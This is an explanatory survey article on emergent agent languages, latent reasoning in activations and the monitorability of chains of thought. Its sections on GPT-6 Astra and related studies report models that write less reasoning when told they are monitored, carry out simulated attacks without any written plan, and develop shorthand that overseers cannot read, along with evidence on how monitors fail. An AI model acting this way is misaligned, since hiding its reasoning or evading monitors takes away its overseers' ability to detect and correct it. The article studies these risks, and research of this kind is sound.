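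The standard experiment is the referential game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Each round has four steps.

1. The speaker sees an object, such as a blue square.
2. It sends a message, which is a short string of symbols from a fixed alphabet.
3. The listener, which doesn't know what the speaker saw, uses the message to pick the object out of several candidates or to describe it.
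4. If the listener is right, both agents get a reward, and training makes the same message and the same response more likely next time.

Agents can earn the full reward with any code that gives each object its own message, as long as the listener learns it. Here are two codes for a world with two colours and two shapes.

| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | aa | aa |
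| red square | ab | bb |
| blue circle | ba | ab |
| blue square | bb | ba |

In the compositional code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In the arbitrary code, the second letter has no meaning of its own, since b means blue after an a but red after a b. Both codes succeed every time, but the compositional one is easier for a person to decode. With ten colours and ten shapes, it has twenty meanings to learn, while an arbitrary code may have a hundred.

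Compositional codes are also rare. There are 40,320 ways to assign eight three-letter messages, one each, to eight objects that differ in three two-valued features, and only 48 of these give each feature its own position in the message. Networks do not arrive at codes at random, but the reward does not favour those 48.

### Limits on vocabulary and memory

Several papers had reported that agents developed readable languages without human help. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examines the conditions that produce such languages. In its game, one agent sees an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, which makes 64 possible objects. The other agent knows which two attributes it must report. It asks two one-symbol questions, gets a one-symbol answer to each, and then names the two values.

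The agents trained on 80 percent of the objects and reached 100 percent accuracy on them in every version of the game. Their accuracy on the remaining objects varied greatly.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answering agent remembers round one | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. In the second version, the first question conveyed the entire task and the two answers had meaning only as a pair, even though there was one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value. Symbols had fixed meanings only in the third version, where the questioning agent always used one symbol to ask for the colour, and one answer to it always meant blue.

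Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabulary and removed the memory in the same step, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The test set also had only about 13 objects.

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, got a readable code with gentler pressure. Their agents moved around a plane with coloured landmarks, and an agent might have a private goal that required another agent to go to the blue one. The agents had 20 symbols available and earned more for using symbols that were already common, so rare ones died out. Separate symbols emerged for actions, landmarks and agents. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it. Communication raised the average test reward from −0.92 to −0.39.

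The published conversations contain words such as "GOTO" and "BLUE", but Mordatch and Abbeel attached these labels by hand. Their labeling was a simple form of recovering a representation, and it was feasible because the vocabulary was small and the researchers had designed everything the agents could talk about.

### Topographic similarity

The usual measure of how compositional a code is, topographic similarity, compares distances between objects with distances between their messages:

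topographic similarity = ρ( d(oᵢ, oⱼ), d(mᵢ, mⱼ) ), taken over all pairs i < j.

Here oᵢ is an object and mᵢ is its message. Distance is often measured by counting the features in which two objects differ and the letters in which two messages differ. ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two distances always rise and fall together. In the table of colours and shapes, the compositional code scores 1. The arbitrary code scores −0.5, partly because a red circle and a red square differ in one feature but two letters.

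A code can have a high score and still be unreadable. Replacing every symbol with a new one leaves the score unchanged, so a reader cannot use the score to work out what the symbols mean. The score also depends on features that the researcher chose, and agents may communicate about something else. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, point out that a code that joins symbols in a fixed order can score the same as one that inserts and deletes symbols in no fixed order.

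In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small OpenAI language model play a referential game with eight objects, and compared five kinds of memory. Agents that remembered only their last 20 rounds had the highest average score, 0.35. In these agents' code, 75 percent of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The listener could still achieve this score because it had to choose among only four candidates each time.

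### Do regular codes work better?

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether agents need a compositional code to describe combinations they have never seen, using objects with two to four attributes and up to 100 values for each. When there were many possible objects, the agents described new combinations almost perfectly. This suggests that Kottur's results were poor partly because that study had so few possible objects.

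More compositional codes were no better at describing new combinations of attributes. Chaabouni and colleagues looked for correlations in 141 settings, using three measures of compositionality, and found four that were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at their threshold of 0.01. Only 11 percent of codes with a topographic similarity above 0.5 achieved more than 80 percent accuracy on new combinations. That accuracy was reached by 90 percent of the codes that scored high on a stricter measure, which tests whether each position in the message carries a single attribute.

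One invented code was partly regular. It used three symbols to describe two attributes. The listener could identify the first attribute from the third symbol alone 89 percent of the time, and the second attribute from the second symbol alone 68 percent of the time. The first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguity in both. Someone who decoded only the second and third symbols would understand most messages but misread the rest without knowing which.

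### What pushes codes towards regularity, and the price

Restricting the channel can help, as it did for Kottur and colleagues, but it makes learning harder. When Mordatch and Abbeel tried a smaller hard limit on vocabulary, training got stuck with several concepts merged together. In the larger worlds that Chaabouni and colleagues studied, pairs of agents needed on average at least 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects to learn the game, although a perfectly compositional code would have needed no surplus.

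Pressure to be brief has a similar drawback. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) gave two networks 1,000 inputs to communicate, some far more common than others, with an alphabet of 40 symbols and a maximum message length of 30. Human languages tend to have short words for common things, but the networks used their longest messages for the most common inputs. The average length was 29.40 symbols, compared with 3.68 for English words. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker was not penalized for length. Adding a length penalty reduced the average to 7.22, but fewer runs succeeded, and with a strong enough penalty the networks could not learn to communicate.

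Introducing new learners can also make a code more regular. In iterated learning, each generation learns the language from a limited sample of the previous generation's messages and has to guess the rest. Regular codes are easier to guess, so they tend to survive. Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) tested part of this by freezing trained speakers and giving them new listeners. The correlation between topographic similarity and the speed of learning was 0.87 for listeners built like the originals, but only 0.35 for listeners with a different design. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, found that on some tasks new agents learn a non-compositional language as fast as a compositional one, or faster. Introducing new learners also takes time, because each one fails at first while it learns the code.

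Large populations should work the same way, since a code must suit many listeners. Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment does not test this, because all of its agents ran on copies of one network.

None of these pressures involves human language. They can make a code regular enough for a patient analyst to decipher, but it still can't be read without that analysis.

### Human words with private meanings

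Starting from human language seems to avoid the problem. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) trained speakers to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick the right one. Most speakers had first learned to write English captions. The table gives success rates on difficult pairs of scenes, where guessing would score 0.50.

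| How the speaker learned | With its training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Captions only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for drift | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Captions and reward together, low weight on captions | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Captions and reward together, high weight on captions | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Reward only selects among a fixed model's captions | 0.83 | 0.86 |

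The speaker that did best with its partner was useless to people. Practising human captions throughout the game kept the sentences closer to ordinary English, but giving the captions more weight reduced success with the partner and did not help people. The last method worked best with people because reward never changed the caption model. The speaker drew 20 captions from the model and learned only which one to send. This limits the speaker to sentences the model already produces, and Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to perform poorly with a more general language model, whose samples may not fit the situation.

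Some of the drift was easy to see, as when one speaker wrote "it is camping camping" and another used "tree" for the ground. To test whether drift could occur without such signs, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target image. When reward trained only the choice of caption, the partner agent scored 0.88 and people scored 0.92. When reward also trained both agents' visual networks, the partner's score rose to 0.96 and people's fell to 0.88.

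In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images, but its partner still chose the correct one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had gained an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the image had a certain brightness. Checking the sentence's grammar and truth would not reveal this extra meaning.

Agents that invent a code may not interpret it the same way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) observes that most studies don't check whether they do, as long as the agents coordinate.

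### Shorthand between language models

In the newest experiments, the agents are language models that can already use English and learn during the game by reading their own history, with no change to their parameters. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) simulates an emergency in which one agent is given the symptoms of a sick alien and another is given the treatments. The treatments change every round, so the agents can't memorise them and have to communicate. Each character they send uses up time. Between rounds, some pairs can discuss what went wrong, with no limit on length.

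The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 characters per round. When they had 150 characters and a discussion stage, pairs of GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 developed a shorthand that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe as incomprehensible to humans. Its average perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on English predicts a text, was about 1,700, compared with 320 for pairs with the 2,000-character limit and no discussion. The shorthand had regular slots, which agents could use to form and understand expressions they had never seen. Two weaker open models failed to invent a language but could learn an existing one by watching others use it.

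Perplexity is an imperfect measure of opacity, since any dense abbreviation will have high perplexity under a model of ordinary English. An overseer can also get the inventors' own account of these codes, which was not possible with the older ones, by recording the discussion stage in which the agents settle their conventions. The overseer can then test that account against the agents' later messages. But newcomers learned the language without seeing these discussions, so it could remain in use after the record of its origin is lost.

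*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models can develop more efficient variants of language when prompted to, and that similar models can develop codes that outsiders struggle to read.

As in earlier work, success is weak evidence that a code is regular. In the experiment by Talebirad and colleagues, the most accurate memory design at one fixed channel size got 83 percent right with a topographic similarity of about zero. Spare capacity also still helps. Agents with a private notebook reached 87 percent accuracy with 25 possible messages for the eight objects, while coordination was fragile with exactly eight messages.

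Earlier networks started with no language and produced opaque codes by default, whereas the agents in *GlossoGen* started with English and abandoned it only when using it put them at too great a disadvantage. Neither experiment trained the models on a shared reward. If developers do that, the results of Lazaridou and colleagues are probably the better guide to what will happen, and the drift might be much harder to notice than shorthand.

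### Sending activations instead of words

Other systems exchange a model's internal numbers instead of symbols. As a language model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and uses them to produce later tokens. This store is called the KV cache. *Agent Primitives* (2026) passes one agent's cache to another, which continues as if it had processed the same text itself. Both agents must run the same model, because one model's cache would not work in a different model.

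*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) removes this restriction by training a network to convert one model's cache into a form that another can use. Accuracy was about 3 to 5 percent higher than when the models exchanged text, and communication was 2.5 times as fast on average. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports early results with a much smaller converter that was 8.5 times as fast as text. These methods transmit the internal code that each model already has, so the agents don't need to invent one.

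The experiments on invented symbols therefore offer little help here, because a cache has no discrete symbols to decode. A converter shows that one model's code can be at least partly translated into another's, but a person cannot read either. If the cache came from a written text, an overseer can read that text instead. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a system, LatentMAS, that also sends the cache built up while the agent reasons without writing, and that part has no corresponding text to read.

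## Reasoning carried out in activations instead of text

When one model sends another its cache, it can pass on reasoning that it never wrote down. A model working alone can also do latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning that it carries out in its activations without writing it as text. This leaves researchers only numbers to study, whereas language drift still leaves them text.

### Why most models have to write

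Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below it. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can take at most 100 steps in sequence before it chooses the next token. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but it can't use a result that a higher layer hasn't produced yet.

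Reading more tokens does not lengthen this sequence of steps. When the model processes a token, a layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so information moves forward through the text and up through the layers. Only the token the model writes returns from the top layer to the bottom, as the next input. The model can therefore spend another 100 steps building on a result from the last layer only if the written text carries that result. Writing 50 tokens allows a sequence of about 5,000 steps.

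Suppose a puzzle gives a starting number and 300 instructions, each applied to the result of the one before. A 100-layer model that needs one layer per instruction runs out of layers after 100 instructions unless it writes down intermediate results. But if the instructions are all additions, the model can add many of the numbers at once and may need only a few layers. A model therefore has to write down intermediate results only when the calculation has no such shortcut.

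Reasoning that fits into a single pass can stay out of the text. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Following a hint probably takes very few sequential steps, so neither model needed to write about it. But an explanation that omits the hint is not necessarily misleading. Exame also cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

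A partial record can still be very useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. In 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

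OpenAI also trained a family of models, the largest with a hundred times the pretraining compute of the smallest. At a similar level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that wrote little. Using the smaller model takes more computing power and slightly reduces capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

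### The capacity of a token and of a vector

A choice among 130,000 possible tokens can convey at most log₂ 130,000 ≈ 17 bits. The activations behind that choice form a list of numbers, or vector, called the hidden state. If it has 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each, it takes up 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as much. The usual argument that text is a bottleneck, and that a model could think better without it, rests on this comparison.

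Neither figure measures the information that a model uses. Written text is predictable, so most tokens convey far less than 17 bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the company's recent models have an average prediction error below 0.8 per token on a held-out dataset. If the unit is the nat, as is usual for this measure, that is less than 1.2 bits.

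The vector's 65,536 bits overstate what a model uses by even more. Many of the numbers vary together, and the last few binary digits of each are mostly rounding noise. A difference between two vectors also matters only if later layers respond to it, and they have to learn to do so in training. Much of a hidden state repeats information that the model could look up from earlier tokens. A vector can hold more than a word, but experiments are needed to show how much more a model can use.

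### Feeding the hidden state back

The simplest way for a language model to reason without writing text is to use the last layer's hidden state as the next input in place of a token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) and called the method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

The researchers started from GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, and trained it on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with a fixed number of vectors that the model produced and took back as input, and later did the same with the first two steps, and so on. Training penalized the model only for errors in predicting the remaining text, not for what the vectors contained, so the vectors came to hold whatever helped it predict that text.

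| Task | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Logic with invented categories (ProntoQA) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Search through a network of categories (ProsQA) | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

On mathematics, the vectors worked much better than no reasoning but worse than text, despite their far greater nominal capacity. They had a clear advantage only on the search task, where many paths lead nowhere. A written solution has to commit to one path at a time. To find out what Coconut did instead, Hao and colleagues switched the model back to text after one or more vectors and measured the probability it gave to each possible next category. After one vector, the probability was spread over several branches, and after a second it was more concentrated. They concluded that a vector can represent several options at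 once, much as a breadth-first search does.

Coconut learned by imitation, with no reward for acting. Its vectors are hard to read because training stopped penalising departures from human wording at those positions. Reward training doesn't penalise such departures in the chain of thought either. Coconut is also slow to train because each vector depends on the one before, so the model can't process them all at once.

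### Looping through the same layers

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, published in 2025, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues lengthened the computation for each token instead. Their model has three parts. Two layers, P, turn the input x into a vector e. A block of four layers, R, then runs repeatedly, and two final layers, C, turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

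e = P(x), sₖ = R(e, sₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, r, and next-token probabilities = C(sᵣ).

The first state, s₀, is random noise. Every loop receives e again, so later loops still have access to the input. With r loops, each token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. At 32 loops that is 132 layers, although the model stores the parameters of only eight. This design is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer.

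The model had 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens of text. The number of loops varied at random during training, with an average of 32, so that the model could work with few or many. Training required no special examples of reasoning. Extra loops improved the model's results, and harder tasks benefited from more of them. Performance on simple questions about everyday situations improved little after the first several loops, while performance on school mathematics kept improving.

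Geiping and colleagues traced how the model's state changed from loop to loop. For many tokens it settled at a fixed point. For some, including numerals in mathematics problems, it followed a regular orbit, and for others it drifted steadily in one direction, which they suggested might count the loops. They had not designed any of these patterns. The patterns show that the model processes different tokens differently, but a reader cannot tell from a circular path what the model is calculating.

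A looped transformer still writes tokens and can produce a chain of thought, but it needs fewer written steps for the same length of computation.

### Attempts to decode latent reasoning

The easiest decoder to try is the model's own output layer, which converts hidden states into words. Hao and colleagues applied it to Coconut's vectors on a problem whose answer was 3 × 3 × 60. The most likely words for the first vector included 9 and 180, either of which a person could calculate as a first step. Shen and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 for CODI, a model that learns to reason in vectors by matching its own written reasoning. Its vectors often decoded to the intermediate results of school mathematics problems, though less often when a problem had more steps.

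Lu, Yang and colleagues got a less encouraging result from the looped model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (2025). They gave it arithmetic problems and tracked how the intermediate result and the final answer ranked in the decoded output. They found little evidence that the intermediate result rose to the top first and then gave way to the answer, as it should if the model worked step by step. What they could read also depended on which layer of the loop they examined and on whether they decoded the state directly or ran it through the final layers first.

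This could mean that the decoders missed the reasoning steps or that the model took few steps for them to find. Lu and colleagues also found that extra loops improved the model's mathematics only slightly when it didn't write out its reasoning, and that it remained far behind models that did.

The successful cases are also limited because they involve school mathematics, where researchers know which intermediate numbers to expect and those numbers exist as tokens. A plan to mislead an overseer has no agreed intermediate values, and a model might represent it in a form that no single word matches. Decoding "180" from a small model is therefore weak evidence that anyone could read a large model's plans.

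### GPT-6 Astra

The possibility of latent reasoning in a major commercial model became news on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts the report, which relied on an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in a form that people cannot read. OpenAI has not published the architecture, and *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) described the accounts of it as rumours.

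Pachocki did not deny the report. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". By the reasoning above, doubling the depth halves the number of passes a long sequential calculation needs, so Astra would still have to write out some of its reasoning on sufficiently long problems. But depth limits only how many steps Astra can take in one pass, and a better-trained model may get much more done in the same number of steps.

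The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some critics objected to even small steps in this direction because they wanted a norm against companies giving up monitorability for performance. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

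OpenAI's own tests found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the model's system card (the safety document published with it) covers more than 13,000 tasks on controllability, a model's ability to change its written reasoning when instructed to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A high score gives overseers less reason to trust the written reasoning.

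When told that someone was monitoring its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote substantially less of it. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only used its tools, so it could carry out those attacks without a written plan. These results don't establish that recurrent depth was the cause, since OpenAI had also changed the model in other ways.

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several other safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced about half as many serious signs of misalignment. Mills (2026) therefore suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. But if models are harder to monitor, the evidence that they are safer is also weaker, at least where it depends on their written reasoning.

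In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### OpenAI's study of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published a broader investigation of the causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) examined the influence of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data that other models had generated. The models ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. Wang and colleagues measured two proxies for monitorability rather than monitorability itself: controllability and how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought.

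| Influence | Effect found |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text after pretraining | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Data generated by models | Can increase controllability |

The pretraining result is probably the hardest to avoid, because predicting text well is the main aim of pretraining. One likely explanation is that people leave out steps when they write. A model that reads "17 × 24 =" has to do the multiplication internally to predict what follows, so training it to predict text better also trains it to calculate without writing out the steps.

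According to Pachocki's figures, the average error per token on OpenAI's main evaluation dataset fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8. Raising e to these powers gives the perplexity, which fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then below 2.2. A perplexity of 2.2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do more without writing. The post asks every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task that its models can do without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds, avoiding looped architectures would slow the loss of monitorability but would not stop it.

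The finding on reinforcement learning differs from earlier results. A study published by OpenAI and university researchers in March 2026 found that training on verifiable reward reduced controllability more than tenfold. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3 percent of its chains of thought when they were 10,000 characters long. That figure is not comparable with Astra's 60.9 percent, because controllability falls as the reasoning gets longer. Still, the two studies suggest that the effect of reward depends on the model and on how developers train it. In 2025 OpenAI had likewise found no meaningful loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs.

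Wang and colleagues call their proxies imperfect but conclude that, together, they indicate more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The proxies measure what models can do, but an overseer also needs to know what they do in practice. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write when allowed to, and a model that follows instructions about its reasoning may never alter it unprompted. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with higher controllability were no better at getting past a monitor.

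### Is latent reasoning a loss if it can be decoded?

The best reason for optimism is that Bush and colleagues could read and change the plans of a Sokoban-playing agent that never wrote anything. The agent is a small looped network that makes three passes before every move. Researchers can run the same kinds of test on a latent reasoner. If decoding becomes reliable, it could reveal computation that the written text has always left out. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, among other methods, for this reason.

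Sokoban, though, has squares, boxes and four directions, and the researchers knew what a plan would look like before they trained a probe. The main advantage of written reasoning is that a reader can notice something nobody thought to look for. Hashim reports that reading chains of thought helped OpenAI catch misaligned behaviour while it was training a new model. Decoders for activations have no comparable record on open-ended tasks. A developer who moves reasoning out of text now therefore loses a useful source of evidence, and a replacement may or may not be developed.

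*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several competing companies, raised this concern. It described monitoring as imperfect, since some misbehaviour goes unnoticed, warned that it might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Pachocki has since gone further, proposing that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not cross until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). The proposal implies that no adequate successor exists yet.

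Written reasoning can also make a monitor worse. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations committed by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions, but 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. A monitor from another developer might have done better, but the result is still a reason to check whether the text helps each monitor.

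*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that developers publish this gain and three other indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it is faithful, and how well monitors detect problems. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

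## What can be recovered in principle

If two different descriptions of an agent fit all the available evidence equally well, better tools can't determine which is correct. Researchers have proved several results about when this happens, both for systems that only observe and for agents that act.

### Observation alone

Suppose that images of a ball vary in only two ways, size and brightness. Call these factors a and b, and suppose that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), independently of the other. The probability density of a pair is then

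p(a, b) = (1/2π) · exp(−(a² + b²)/2).

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

u = (a − b)/√2 and v = (a + b)/√2.

Since u² + v² = a² + b², u and v have the same joint density as a and b, so they are also independent standard Gaussians. Every image corresponds to one pair (u, v), just as it corresponds to one pair (a, b), so a model built on u and v generates the same images with the same frequencies. We therefore cannot tell from the images that size and brightness are the original factors and that u and v are mixtures of them. A network could represent every image perfectly using u and v without having a unit for size.

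Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem arises for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to scramble such factors so that each new factor depends on all the old ones while the overall distribution stays the same. A rotation is enough for Gaussian factors, but other distributions may need a nonlinear scrambling. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with unlimited data.

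The theorem applies to arbitrary data, but real data may have extra structure, and a learning method may have built-in biases that happen to suit that structure. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods designed to separate factors on seven image datasets, with six settings per method and 50 random seeds. Across more than 12,000 models, the seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

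The theorem is less of an obstacle to someone who already has a concept in mind. In the example, a = (u + v)/√2, so a linear probe trained on images labelled by size would find it easily. The rotation hides only the fact that size is one of the original factors. The result therefore matters most for concepts that nobody has thought to label, which Hewitt and colleagues expect to find in superhuman systems.

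### What acting adds

Suppose an agent has a button that makes the ball larger by an amount d and leaves its brightness alone. Pressing it changes u and v by d/√2 each. If we assume that each action changes only one factor, we can reject u and v in favour of a and b. The order of the factors and the units of size remain arbitrary, so the factors are identifiable only up to relabelling and rescaling. The conclusion also depends on the assumption about the button, because if a button made the ball larger and brighter by equal amounts, the same reasoning would select v.

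Researchers in causal representation learning have turned this idea into theorems. In one method, BISCUIT, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues published in 2023, each factor has a yes-or-no interaction variable that records whether the agent's action affects it at that moment. The method has to infer these variables. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the main requirement is that each factor has its own pattern of interactions. For n factors the agent needs at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions, which is only 8 for 100 factors, because one action may affect many of them at once. The theorem also assumes that the images fully determine the factors, and that factors influence one another only from one time step to the next.

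Real agents often violate these assumptions. A robot's camera shows only part of the scene, and a push can be strong or weak instead of just present or absent. An agent with a settled policy mostly repeats what works, so two factors it always changes together stay inseparable in its experience.

A more basic difference is that BISCUIT trains a network to reproduce images and keep each factor in its own part of the representation, while a policy network is trained to earn reward. Training for reward doesn't directly favor storing factors separately, or storing a factor that never affects the reward. The theorem describes what a purpose-built learner could recover from an agent's experience, but the agent's own network may arrange the same information quite differently.

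Reward did produce separate factors in one very small system. Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, gave an agent 27 objects identified only by number. The objects varied in mass, size and charge, with three levels of each. The agent could choose among six experiments, two for each property, and earned a reward for predicting the outcome. A layer of nine units connected the objects to the predictions, and every decision passed through exactly one of these units.

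After 5 million rounds, individual middle units represented particular levels of a property. Ried and colleagues counted the hidden properties by checking which units predicted which experiments. The average count over 20 agents was 3.00 ± 0.32, and the true number was three. Nothing in the agent corresponded to the word "mass", which the researchers supplied afterwards.

These agents were right 69 ± 25 percent of the time on a combination of object and experiment left out of training. Agents without the middle layer did no better than chance (one third), although they had learned the trained combinations in only 10,000 rounds. The conditions were unusually favourable, since each experiment tested only one property and the designers had given the middle layer one unit for every level of every property. This method of reading would not work on the distributed code of an ordinary neural network.

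### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Another approach is to work out what the agent's behaviour implies, without examining its network. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals encodes a model of its environment in its policy. They define a world model as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

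The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. It receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a set of alternatives joined by "or", and its depth is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible, where δ is called the failure rate.

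To extract the model, researchers offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot stands on an icy floor, and its "forward" action takes it from one particular square to the next with a probability p that the researchers don't know. They give it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- turn left now, then try "forward" from that square 20 times and succeed at most k times;
- turn right now, then try "forward" from that square 20 times and succeed more than k times.

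The robot's first action shows which bet it chose. If p is 0.7, the chance of more than 13 successes is 0.61 and the chance of more than 14 is 0.42, so a perfect agent turns right for every k up to 13 and left from 14 onwards. The researchers see the switch at 14 and estimate p as 14/20, or 0.7. They repeat this for every state, action and next state to obtain the whole model.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

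√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each try takes two sub-goals, one for the action and one for its result, so with the opening turn the example has a depth of 41. With a failure rate of 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within 0.11 of the truth. Guaranteeing an estimate within 0.01 would require the agent to be competent at goals of about 4,700 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be learned from the choices of an agent that cares only about the next state, even if the agent is perfect.

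Tests of the procedure used a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from random walks, and those trained on longer walks could achieve deeper goals. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the average failure rate stayed at or below 4 percent.

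### A model of the world is not the agent's code

The procedure never examines the agent's activations, so two networks that make the same choices yield the same model, even if they compute them differently. Like a probe, it can't reveal a concept the researchers lack, because they have to write the goals using states they have already listed.

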